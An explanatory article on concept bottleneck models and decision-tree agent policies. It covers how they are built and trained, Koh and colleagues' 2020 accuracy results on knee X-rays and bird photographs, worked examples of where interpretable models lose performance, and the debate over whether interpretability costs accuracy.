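# Concept bottleneck models and intrinsically interpretable agents: how they are built, how far they scale and what transparency costs

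## What makes a model interpretable by design

An intrinsically interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose own decision process, or a stated part of it, is in a form people can read. Most of the accurate models in use today are not interpretable in this way. A neural network, the kind of model behind modern image recognition and language software, computes its output from an input through layers of arithmetic with thousands to billions of learned numbers, and the individual numbers seldom mean anything to a person. One remedy is a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates properties that people have names for, such as whether a bird's wing is blue, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. An intrinsically interpretable agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment and chooses each action by a rule that people can inspect, often a small decision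 tree.

A model can score well on test data and still be unfit for use, which is one reason people want to be able to read it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that made them safer. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would only have confirmed its rule about asthma, but a doctor who could read the rule could have objected to it.

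### Explaining a model and reading one

Suppose a hospital wants a program that grades the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays. The usual approach is to train a neural network on many X-rays that radiologists have graded, so that it predicts the grade directly from the pixels. A radiologist who doubts one of its grades can see only the X-ray and the grade, with no intermediate findings to check.

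A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, computed after training by a method that was not part of the training. For images, the usual choice is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A saliency map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network computes from them.

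A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original. Rudin points out that if a surrogate agrees with the original on 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even a surrogate that agrees closely with the original can misrepresent how it works. In the American reoffending data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal record correlate with race. A surrogate could therefore use a rule about race to reproduce most outputs of a model that uses only age and criminal record, and a defendant who read that rule would be misled about why he got his score.

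Probes come closest to what the radiologist wants. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a named property, such as a bone spur, from the network's internal values. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) relay the standard objection that a probe's success may reflect only a correlation and does not show that the network uses the property.

The alternative is to put the named properties on the route from picture to grade. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with ten properties that radiologists already use when they grade a knee, among them bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. Each of these is a *concept*, a property that people can name and recognise in an input, tied to a variable inside the model. The *concept encoder*, written g, maps the X-ray x to ten concept values, and the *head*,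 written f, maps the ten values to a grade. The whole model is the composition f(g(x)). Since f never receives x, nothing reaches the grade except through the ten values. Two scores describe such a model: *task accuracy* is how often the final output is right, and *concept accuracy* is how often the predicted concepts are right. (Where the output is a number on a scale, as it is for the knees, the size of the error takes the place of "how often".)

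Koh and colleagues also compared the bottleneck's concept values with those from linear probes trained on a standard network. On the X-rays, the best probe had an average root mean square error of 0.68 against the radiologists' concept scores, and the bottleneck about 0.53. On a bird-identification task with 112 yes/no concepts, the probe got 9% of the concepts wrong and the bottleneck 3%. Part of this gap arises because the bottleneck's whole encoder learned from concept labels, while a probe can only pick up what a network trained without them happens to contain. Being able to change a single concept matters more than the difference in accuracy. With a bottleneck, the radiologist can overwrite the bone-spur value and the head computes a new grade. Even a perfect probe gives no clear way to change the network's estimate of one concept without affecting the rest, so it is hard to check whether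 that concept affected the grade.

Lipton warns that the division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations is not absolute, and a common practice with agents supports this. Researchers often train a neural network to act and then fit a decision tree to its behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) classes trees as surrogates, which are readable substitutes for an opaque decision rule. An earlier review, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), counts conversion after training as one way to produce an intrinsically interpretable agent. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how the tree is used. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is an explanation and may be unfaithful. If the tree replaces the network, people can read the model that chooses the actions, and having been derived from a network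 does not make it less readable.

### Agents, policies and trees

An X-ray grader handles one picture at a time. An agent acts over and over, and each action affects the situation it meets next. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error: the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring in more reward. The rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes is its *policy*. Training aims to raise the *return*, the total reward that the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

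return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At the typical setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Return measures how well an agent performs, as task accuracy does for a classifier, so any performance lost by making the agent interpretable appears as lower return.

A *decision tree* is a set of nested yes/no tests. Each inner node compares one input with a threshold, each answer leads to another node, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds the output. In a tree that serves as a policy, every leaf holds an action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one with three tests for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart slides left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a point for every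 step that the pole stays up. In words, the tree runs:

- Is the pole turning to the left?
  - If yes, is it also leaning to the left? If so, move left. If not, move right.
  - If no, is it leaning to the right? If so, move right. If not, move left.

A tree with four leaves is enough for a near-optimal return on this task. All four paths follow roughly the same rule, which is to move towards the side on which the pole leans. Vos and Verwer describe the two branches as "almost equal", and the small difference must lie in the exact angle at which each branch switches from left to right. The first test determines which angle applies. Even a good paraphrase that omits these angles makes the first test look unnecessary and loses part of the policy, although the tree has only three tests.

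### Three senses of "readable"

Calling a model readable may mean that a person can follow its whole computation, follow one stage of it, or predict what an edit will do. Much confusion comes from not distinguishing these meanings.

A model has what Lipton calls *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. The CartPole tree easily meets this standard, but not every tree does. Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently readable, since a deep enough tree or a linear formula with enough terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He adds that a tree's size may grow much faster than the length of the path through it. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 tests, but each decision uses only six, so a person could check a single action in seconds without understanding the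 whole policy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's terms to classify its candidate models and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that people can follow small trees. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes earlier work for claiming that tree policies have an advantage over opaque ones without running human experiments. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave fifteen people a CartPole tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an answer) and a neural network with its weights simplified so that its output was easier to calculate by hand. Participants used each one to work out what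 the agent would do in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable and usable than the network, and finished faster with them. When shown the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. This is decent evidence that people can follow small trees on an easy task, but it does not extend to large trees, and ratings and completion times do not measure whether people answered correctly.

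Concept bottlenecks meet a more modest aim, which is to let people follow one stage of the model's reasoning. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective interpretability: the reasoning is open at the level of concepts, while the encoder that produces them may be as complex as any deep network. The radiologist can see that the model registered a bone spur, but not what in the pixels led to that. Even the open stage has to be simple to count as interpretable. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a linear head, in which each concept raises or lowers each species' score by a fixed amount. For X-rays, they used a small three-layer network with ten meaningful inputs, but nobody would follow its arithmetic by hand.

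A user can test how a concept affects a prediction by editing its value. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model wrongly detects a bed in a photograph of a living room, with a strength of 0.8. When the user sets the value to 0.0, the prediction changes to "living room". With a linear head, she could have calculated the effect in advance from the concept's weight. With a more complicated head, she has to run it, but she can still attribute any change in the prediction to her edit because only one value has changed. Many models that display concepts fail this test. Koh and colleagues mention networks that predict the concepts and the label side by side from the same input. Overwriting a concept in these networks doesn't change the label, because the label isn't computed from the concepts. They also stress that an edit changes the model's estimate, not the patient. If swelling accompanies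 arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling value can still make the predicted grade more accurate, although removing the swelling would not cure the knee.

A concept bottleneck has one readable stage, and a person can edit its concepts, test the effect and, if the head is simple, predict it. Both the readability and the edits depend on how accurate the concepts are. If the variable called "bone spur" does not track bone spurs, an edit to it has no clear meaning. A small tree offers all three kinds of readability. A person can trace it from top to bottom, inspect any branch alone, and tell that changing a leaf will affect only the situations that lead to it.

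A tree policy is interpretable only if its inputs mean something. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a paper on training tree policies, states this condition when it applies Lipton's terms to trees. Vos and Verwer chose environments with informative inputs, such as the position of a cart, over image-based ones, where each test would compare a single pixel with a threshold. A tree for an agent that sees through a camera would need something like a concept encoder to supply its inputs. Even with meaningful inputs, a tree shows only what the agent will do in a given state. No policy format can show by itself where the agent will be two hundred steps later or how an edit will change its return, because both also depend on the environment.

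### From attributes to concept bottlenecks

Both designs predate their current names. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* traces tree policies to an algorithm that Chapman and Kaelbling published in 1991. Concept bottlenecks grew out of computer vision work on "attributes", particularly two papers from 2009.

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. It ran 65 classifiers on each face, for attributes such as gender, hair colour and eyeglasses, and a final classifier compared the two lists of scores. Labelling was the main burden, since 1,000 or more examples per attribute meant at least 65,000 labels. On the standard benchmark of the time, this method cut the error rate by about 24% relative to the previous best. A second method scored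 parts of each face for their likeness to 60 reference people, which captured resemblances that are hard to put into words. It cut the previous best error rate by 26%, and the two methods together cut it by 32%, so the named attributes had left out some useful information.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) showed in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* that a system could recognise a kind of animal from a description of its attributes, without any training images of it. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, and people had described each kind using 85 attributes.

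Neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon outperformed such systems, and readable intermediate steps came to seem like a sacrifice of accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived the scheme in modern networks, named it the "concept bottleneck model", and reported accuracy competitive with that of unrestricted networks. Knab and colleagues survey 2 papers from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. These counts cover only the papers in their survey, but the upward trend is clear. They attribute part of the growth to language and vision-language models, which have made it feasible to obtain large numbers of concepts.

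Two questions have remained as these designs have grown. The first is how much task accuracy or return a model loses by being readable, and under what conditions. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, while Knab and colleagues describe the trade-off as persistent. The second is whether models stay readable at scale. Vos and Verwer needed a decision tree with four leaves to keep a pole balanced on a cart. When the cart first had to swing the pole up from hanging, near-optimal trees needed between 64 and 128 leaves. Vos and Verwer concede that even a tree they had limited to 32 leaves might be too large for anyone to interpret completely.

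## How a concept bottleneck model is built and trained

Almost any neural network that maps pictures to answers can become a concept bottleneck model, provided that its designers have labels for the concepts. Koh and colleagues take one layer of the network, resize it so that it has exactly k units, one for each of k named concepts, and add a penalty during training that pulls each unit towards the human labels for its concept. The layers up to and including that one make up the concept encoder g, and the layers after it make up the head f. For a knee X-ray, the computation f(g(x)) has four steps:

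1. The input x is an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels.
2. An 18-layer image network turns the pixels into a list of unnamed features. Koh and colleagues started from a network that had learned to sort everyday photographs, and adjusted its later layers to X-rays.
3. One more layer turns the features into ten concept values. Steps 2 and 3 together are the encoder g.
4. The head f computes the grade from the ten values.

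How much of step 4 a radiologist can follow depends on the kind of head.

### What a linear head shows

Suppose a small model decides whether a photograph shows a northern cardinal, a red bird with a crest. Its encoder gives a probability of 0.9 for a red body, 0.2 for a striped breast and 0.7 for a crest. A linear head multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds a constant, the bias:

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
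|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.80 |
| Striped breast | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Crest | 0.7 | 1.5 | +1.05 |
| Bias | | | −1.50 |
| **Score** | | | **1.15** |

The logistic function converts the score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−1.15), or about 0.76.

The contributions add up to the score, and each depends only on its own concept. If the crest value fell to 0, the score would drop by exactly 1.05, whatever the other two values were. With 200 species instead of one yes/no question, each species has its own set of weights, and the differences between their contributions explain why the model chooses one species over another.

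A concept's contribution to the score is exact, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting score. Removing the crest lowers the cardinal's score by 1.05, which reduces its probability from 0.76 to about 0.52. If the score had started at 4, the same drop would have reduced the probability only from 0.98 to 0.95.

The contributions also depend on what counts as zero. In the table, a concept with value 0 contributes nothing, so the absence of stripes can never appear as a reason. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which describes a design that gets its concept names from a language model, avoids this by rescaling each concept to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. In a woodpecker model built this way, "a red head" is the main reason listed for predicting the red-headed woodpecker, and the absence of "a rosy breast" is another. If striped breasts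 averaged 0.6 in the cardinal model's training data, a value of 0.2 would be 0.4 below average, and the contribution of stripes would change from −0.2 to +0.4. The bias would change to offset the difference, so the score would stay at 1.15. Both lists of contributions are exact, but the first shows how the score builds up from zero, while the second shows how this bird differs from an average one.

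The knee model's head is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units and about 3,150 learned parameters, compared with eleven for a linear head. It can represent interactions between concepts. For instance, a bone spur might raise the grade only when the joint space is also narrow. The spur's contribution would then be zero for one patient and large for another, so no fixed weight could describe it. Dividing the effect between the spur and the narrow joint space would require a post-hoc method.

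The gain in accuracy from a nonlinear head can be small. When Koh and colleagues replaced the head of their knee X-ray model with a single linear layer, the task error before any corrections was about the same, but correcting concepts then helped less, for reasons they could not explain. Other tasks may depend more on interactions between concepts. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, argue that logistic regression, the usual linear head, may miss complex interactions. Their own head stores a template for each class that marks each concept as present or absent, and it picks the class whose template is closest to the predicted concept values. In one of their examples, the distance to the closest template is 1.4, of which 0.5 comes from one concept that the template marks as absent but the encoder scored at 0.5.

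*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes linear heads as the norm and lists neural additive models among the exceptions. An additive head passes each concept through its own small network and sums the results, so it cannot model interactions between concepts. As with a linear head, the contributions add up exactly, but a concept's effect can follow a curve instead of a straight line.

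A linear head is informative only if the encoder beneath it is non-linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent designs take features z from a ready-made image network, compute the concept values as W₁z and compute the class scores as W₂W₁z. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on z, and the concept names may have no bearing on its answers. Such models scored above 85% on a 100-class image task with random strings of letters as their "concepts", and again with terms from Roman law. According to Tapli and colleagues, early bottleneck models avoided the problem because their encoders were non-linear, and adding a simple non-linear step to the encoder is enough to make the choice of concepts matter again.

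### What the training data must contain

In the original design, each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and the correct output y. The concept labels are needed only for training, because afterwards the encoder estimates the concepts itself.

The knee data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. They trained on 21,340 observations and split the data so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The ten concepts cover bone spurs and hardening of the bone at four places each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. They dropped eight other findings, such as cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The encoder had too few positive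 examples to learn these findings, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

Some of the labels were assumptions. Radiologists had recorded most of the findings only for participants with established arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set these findings to zero for everyone else. As a result, the concepts could not separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so the researchers merged the two grades and predicted a grade from 0 to 3. This fitted the task to what the concepts could express, which makes it easier for a bottleneck to do well.

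For the bird task, Koh and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the split following their preparation has 4,794 photographs for training, 1,200 for validation (used to choose settings such as λ, described below) and 5,794 for testing. That leaves about 24 training photographs per species. The dataset has 312 yes/no attributes, but each label came from a single crowdworker without expert knowledge, and one might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that applied to at least ten species.

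The vote removed much of the noise, but it also gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A young bird gets the same labels as an adult, and a bird with its belly hidden still gets the belly colour of its species. A head trained on these labels therefore receives at most 200 different lists of concepts, one per species.

The encoder and the head can also learn from different data. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model with six concepts to tell two kinds of sparrow apart. They trained the concept detectors on 28,470 concept labels, or 4,745 photographs at six labels each. They trained the head on 51 photographs, 25 of one sparrow and 26 of the other. The model reached 81.4% accuracy on new photographs.

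### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts a model's learned numbers to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. A concept bottleneck model has a concept loss, L_C, which compares a predicted concept with its label, and a task loss, L_Y, which compares the final output with the correct one. Koh and colleagues used squared error for both losses on the knee data, and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, on the bird data. Below, i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts.

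*Independent training* fits the encoder and the head separately, and gives the head the true concept labels as inputs:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

The cardinal head would learn from concept values that are always exactly 0 or 1 and are treated as correct. On a new photograph it receives the encoder's estimates instead, such as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and some of those are wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and testing. The head may have put a large weight on a concept that the encoder detects poorly, because it was trained without the encoder's errors.

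*Sequential training* fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then trains the head on the encoder's predictions:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

If the encoder often mistakes ruffled feathers for a crest, the head can learn a smaller weight for crests. The head receives the same kind of values from the encoder at test time as in training, but the match is imperfect because an encoder is usually more accurate on its training pictures than on new ones.

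*Joint training* fits both parts at once on a combined loss:

f and g together minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

As in sequential training, the head in joint training learns from predicted concept values, but the encoder is also updated to reduce the task loss. The total loss is the task loss plus λ times the summed concept loss, so a larger λ favors concept accuracy over task accuracy. Suppose a small change to the encoder would lower the task loss by 0.05 and raise the summed concept loss by 0.5. The change would raise the total loss by 0.45 if λ = 1 but lower it by 0.045 if λ = 0.01, so training would favor it only in the second case. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels lose their effect and the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large λ gives the same result as sequential training. A low λ can also allow leakage, in which the predicted concept values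 contain information about the answer beyond the concepts they are named for.

Values of λ from different models are hard to compare. For each task, Koh and colleagues chose the value with the highest task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The formula sums over concepts, so the weight on the average concept loss is 10 for the knees and 1.12 for the birds, about a ninefold difference rather than a hundredfold one. The losses for the two tasks are also in different units.

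Designers also have to choose the form of the concepts passed to the head. *Hard* concepts are yes/no values, and *soft* concepts are probabilities or other scores. If the cardinal model rounded its three values to 1, 0 and 1, the score would rise to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88, because rounding removes the encoder's uncertainty about the crest. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" only for independently trained models with yes/no concepts, and distinguishes jointly trained models that pass on probabilities from those that pass on *logits*. A logit is a probability converted to an unbounded scale, so 0.9 becomes about 2.2, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.2 becomes about −1.4.

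Koh and colleagues passed logits to the head in their sequential and joint bird models. Probabilities are much easier for people to read and correct, but using them instead raised the joint bird model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%. The researchers suspect that squeezing values into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

### The accuracy results of 2020

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes with a standard network that had the same layers but no concept loss. They also tested a standard network without the narrow layer, and a "multitask" network, the kind that predicts concepts and answer side by side. Lower numbers are better throughout:

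| Model | Knee grade (RMSE, scale 0–3) | Bird species (error) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% | – | – |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

Making the model readable did not worsen its predictions on the knee data. The sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network, by more than the variation between training runs, and the independent model was about level with it. However, this task is close to the best case for a bottleneck, because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, and merging grades removed a distinction that the concepts could not capture.

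The bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on the birds, which are a harder test. The joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, or about 140 more wrong answers on the 5,794 test photographs. The sequential model's was 6.8 points higher, or about 390 more wrong answers. Koh and colleagues describe the bottlenecks as comparable to standard networks overall, which is fair for the joint model but overstates how well the other two did. A concept error of 3.4% over 112 concepts comes to nearly four wrong values per photograph, and closely related species may differ in only a few.

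The multitask network is arguably a fairer comparison than the standard network, because it learned from the same concept labels as the bottleneck models. It had the lowest error on birds, so the concept labels helped. The joint model's error on birds was 3.7 points higher than the multitask network's because it had to send everything through the concepts. On the knee task, the joint and sequential models matched the multitask network.

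Concept labels can also reduce the number of images a model needs. On knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. Each X-ray carried eleven labels instead of one, so the total number of labels did not fall. But a new X-ray requires another patient and examination, while a doctor already reading one can add ten findings at less expense. Concept labels hardly reduced the number of bird images needed. The joint model performed slightly better than the standard network when data were scarce, and both outperformed the other two bottlenecks at every training set size.

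Koh and colleagues worked out a simplified case that helps to explain the difference. They assumed that every relationship is linear and that the output depends on the input only through the concepts. *Excess error* is the error a model makes beyond that of the best possible predictor. For very large training sets, they proved that

excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

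Here k is the number of concepts, d the number of input dimensions, σ_C² the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the output. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, concept noise of 0.1 and output noise of 1, the bound is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. Swapping the two noise levels raises the bound to 0.91, which guarantees almost no advantage. A few clean concepts therefore help most when the final labels are noisy. The result assumes that the concepts are sufficient for the task, so it doesn't apply when they omit information the task needs.

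The bottleneck models also made fewer errors than the standard network when the backgrounds of bird photographs changed between training and testing. For training, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they reshuffled the backgrounds. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 49.6% for the sequential model and 48.2% for the joint and independent models. A concept such as "black wing" applies to many species and so appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poor guide to the concept. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to give the same protection.

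### The basic design in 2026

Recent models still resemble the 2020 design. In the more than 100 papers that Knab and colleagues review, linear heads are by far the most common, most models pass soft concepts to the head, and over 80% of the papers deal only with images. All three training schemes remain in use, and the survey finds that none is dominant. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a linear head and the same image network that Koh and colleagues used for birds. Bogani and colleagues chose independent training and a linear head for their user studies.

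The assumption that has held up least well is that every training example comes with concept labels. In their survey, Knab and colleagues call full annotation a practical burden and note that designers may not know the complete set of concepts in advance. This is partly why many newer models rely on language and vision-language models. Overall, they consider concept bottlenecks promising, but not a universal solution to interpretability.

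The 2020 accuracy figures are also an uncertain baseline. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 69.87% accuracy on the bird task for a sequential model and 70.38% for an independent one, about six points below what Koh and colleagues obtained with the same two schemes. Part of the difference may arise because Koh and colleagues retrained their final bird models on the training and validation photographs combined. The six-point gap between nominally identical methods is nearly as large as the loss of accuracy that Koh and colleagues measured for the sequential bottleneck.

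## Where performance can be lost

The joint bottleneck that Koh and colleagues trained made more errors than a standard network on birds and slightly smaller ones on knees. A difference in accuracy does not by itself show what caused it. A readable model can lose performance, or cost more for the same performance, in five ways:

- The concept set may be incomplete, so that something in the input that matters for the output has no name in the model.
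- The encoder may predict the concepts wrongly.
- The head may be too simple for the way the concepts determine the output.
- Training may fail to find a good readable model even though one exists.
- Concept labels cost money and a concept layer can add parameters. The same budget could have paid for more images or a larger opaque network.

The list also applies to a tree policy, whose input variables play the part of the concepts and whose tree is the head.

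### An example with two coins

Suppose each input is a picture of two fair coins, tossed independently. Concept a is true if the first coin shows heads, and concept b is true if the second does. The correct output is "yes" if exactly one of a and b is true.

If the model names only a, no head can be right more than 50% of the time, because the unnamed coin makes the answer "yes" in half the cases whatever a is. Naming b as well completes the concept set, but a linear head still fails. Its score is s(a, b) = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, so

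s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

whatever the weights are. A perfect head would need both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. The best it can do is get three of the four cases right, for instance by answering "yes" whenever either coin shows heads, which gives 75%. An additive head satisfies the same equation and does no better. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of additive models: they lose performance on data dominated by interactions among several variables, although they remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones. A decision tree of depth 2 solves the coin problem completely. It tests a, then tests b on each branch.

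If the encoder gets each concept wrong 10% of the time, independently, the tree's accuracy falls to 82%. The tree is right when both concepts are right (probability 0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), because two errors cancel.

| Model | Concepts always right | Each concept wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only a named | 50% | 50% |
| Both named, linear head | 75% | 66% |
| Both named, depth-2 tree | 100% | 82% |

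The losses in this table are not additive. With the linear head and the faulty encoder, accuracy is 66%. Repairing the encoder first adds 9 points, and replacing the head then adds 25. In the opposite order, replacing the head adds 16 points and repairing the encoder adds 18. The number of points a model loses to concept errors therefore depends on which head it has.

With more concepts, small errors can ruin the output. Let the answer be the parity of k concepts, that is, whether an odd number of them are true, and let each be wrong independently with probability e. The answer is right whenever the number of errors is even, which happens with probability

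(1 + (1 − 2e)ᵏ) / 2

For k = 10 and e = 0.1 this is about 55%, barely better than guessing, although each concept is 90% accurate. Parity is an extreme case. If nine concepts all had the same value as the answer, and each was predicted with an independent 10% error rate, a majority vote would be right 99.9% of the time. The same concept accuracy can therefore produce very different output accuracy, depending on how much the concepts overlap and how the output depends on them.

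### The information limit

Information theory gives a general form of the first two losses. The mutual information I(y; c) measures, in bits, how much knowing c reduces uncertainty about y. If the encoder computes the concept values c from the input x alone, then

I(y; c) ≤ I(y; x)

The concepts cannot carry more information about the output than the input does. In the coin example, the picture determines the answer, so it carries 1 bit. Concept a alone carries 0 bits. Both concepts together carry 1 bit if they are correct, but only about 0.32 bits if each is wrong 10% of the time.

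The two sides are equal only if the concepts capture everything in the input that helps predict the output. Knab and colleagues call this an implicit assumption of the design and write that performance "necessarily degrades" when the concepts leave out something the task requires. They add that more concepts or a more complex head can recover the loss but make the model harder to interpret. Designers can also let information outside the named concepts reach the output through a side channel, with a similar loss of interpretability.

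The limit applies to the best possible predictors, which would need unlimited data. Real models learn from limited data, so a bottleneck can still beat a standard network, as it did in grading the knee X-rays. Concept labels give the encoder guidance during training that the X-rays and grades alone do not provide. The limit also does not cover concept values that a person has corrected, because the corrections do not come from the model's input.

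### Training, labels and parameters

The coins also show how training can fail even when the right model is available. Many tree-learning methods are greedy, meaning they add one test at a time and choose whichever helps most at that moment. Testing *a* or *b* alone leaves the answer at 50/50, so a greedy method that stops when no single test helps would stop before its first test, with 50% accuracy, although a perfect tree needs only three tests.

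Rudin makes this failure central to her case for interpretable models. She says that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy, and that their users cannot easily tell whether a poor result comes from the algorithm or from the limits placed on the model. Her alternative is to search for the model that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ · size of the model

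where size might be the number of leaves in a tree. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. (This λ is unrelated to the one that weights the concept loss in joint training.) Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in the worst case, though specialised algorithms can manage it for some practical data sets. The search takes time even when it succeeds: *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that methods which explicitly optimise for sparse models train significantly more slowly, and calls this an "interpretability tax".

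The amount of labelling work depends on whether people label each photograph or each species. Marking all 312 attributes on each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements. Describing each of the 200 species once, using the 112 attributes in the bird model, would take only 22,400, but the labels would be less accurate.

A concept layer can make a network smaller or larger. If an image network produces 1,000 features and the model classifies images into 200 species, a direct linear layer needs 200,000 weights. Adding a layer of 112 concepts between the features and the species reduces this to 134,400, while a layer of 5,000 concepts increases it to 6 million. If the larger model is more accurate, the gain may come from the extra weights rather than the concepts.

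### Is there a trade-off at all?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, states the conventional view that more explainable families of models tend to be less accurate. It describes rule sets, decision trees and linear models as the easiest to understand but often modest or low in accuracy, particularly on complex tasks, and illustrates the trade-off with a chart. Rudin had already criticized a similar chart, from a funding announcement by DARPA, the American military's research agency, because it had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also questioned whether it is fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

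Her own claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. She denies that a trade-off is necessary, and says it is often absent when the data are structured and have meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. She reports that logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well as deep networks on such data.

One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. The result is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about machine learning because, by her account, experts designed COMPAS by hand and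 it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides better evidence. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but an additive model that people could read won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

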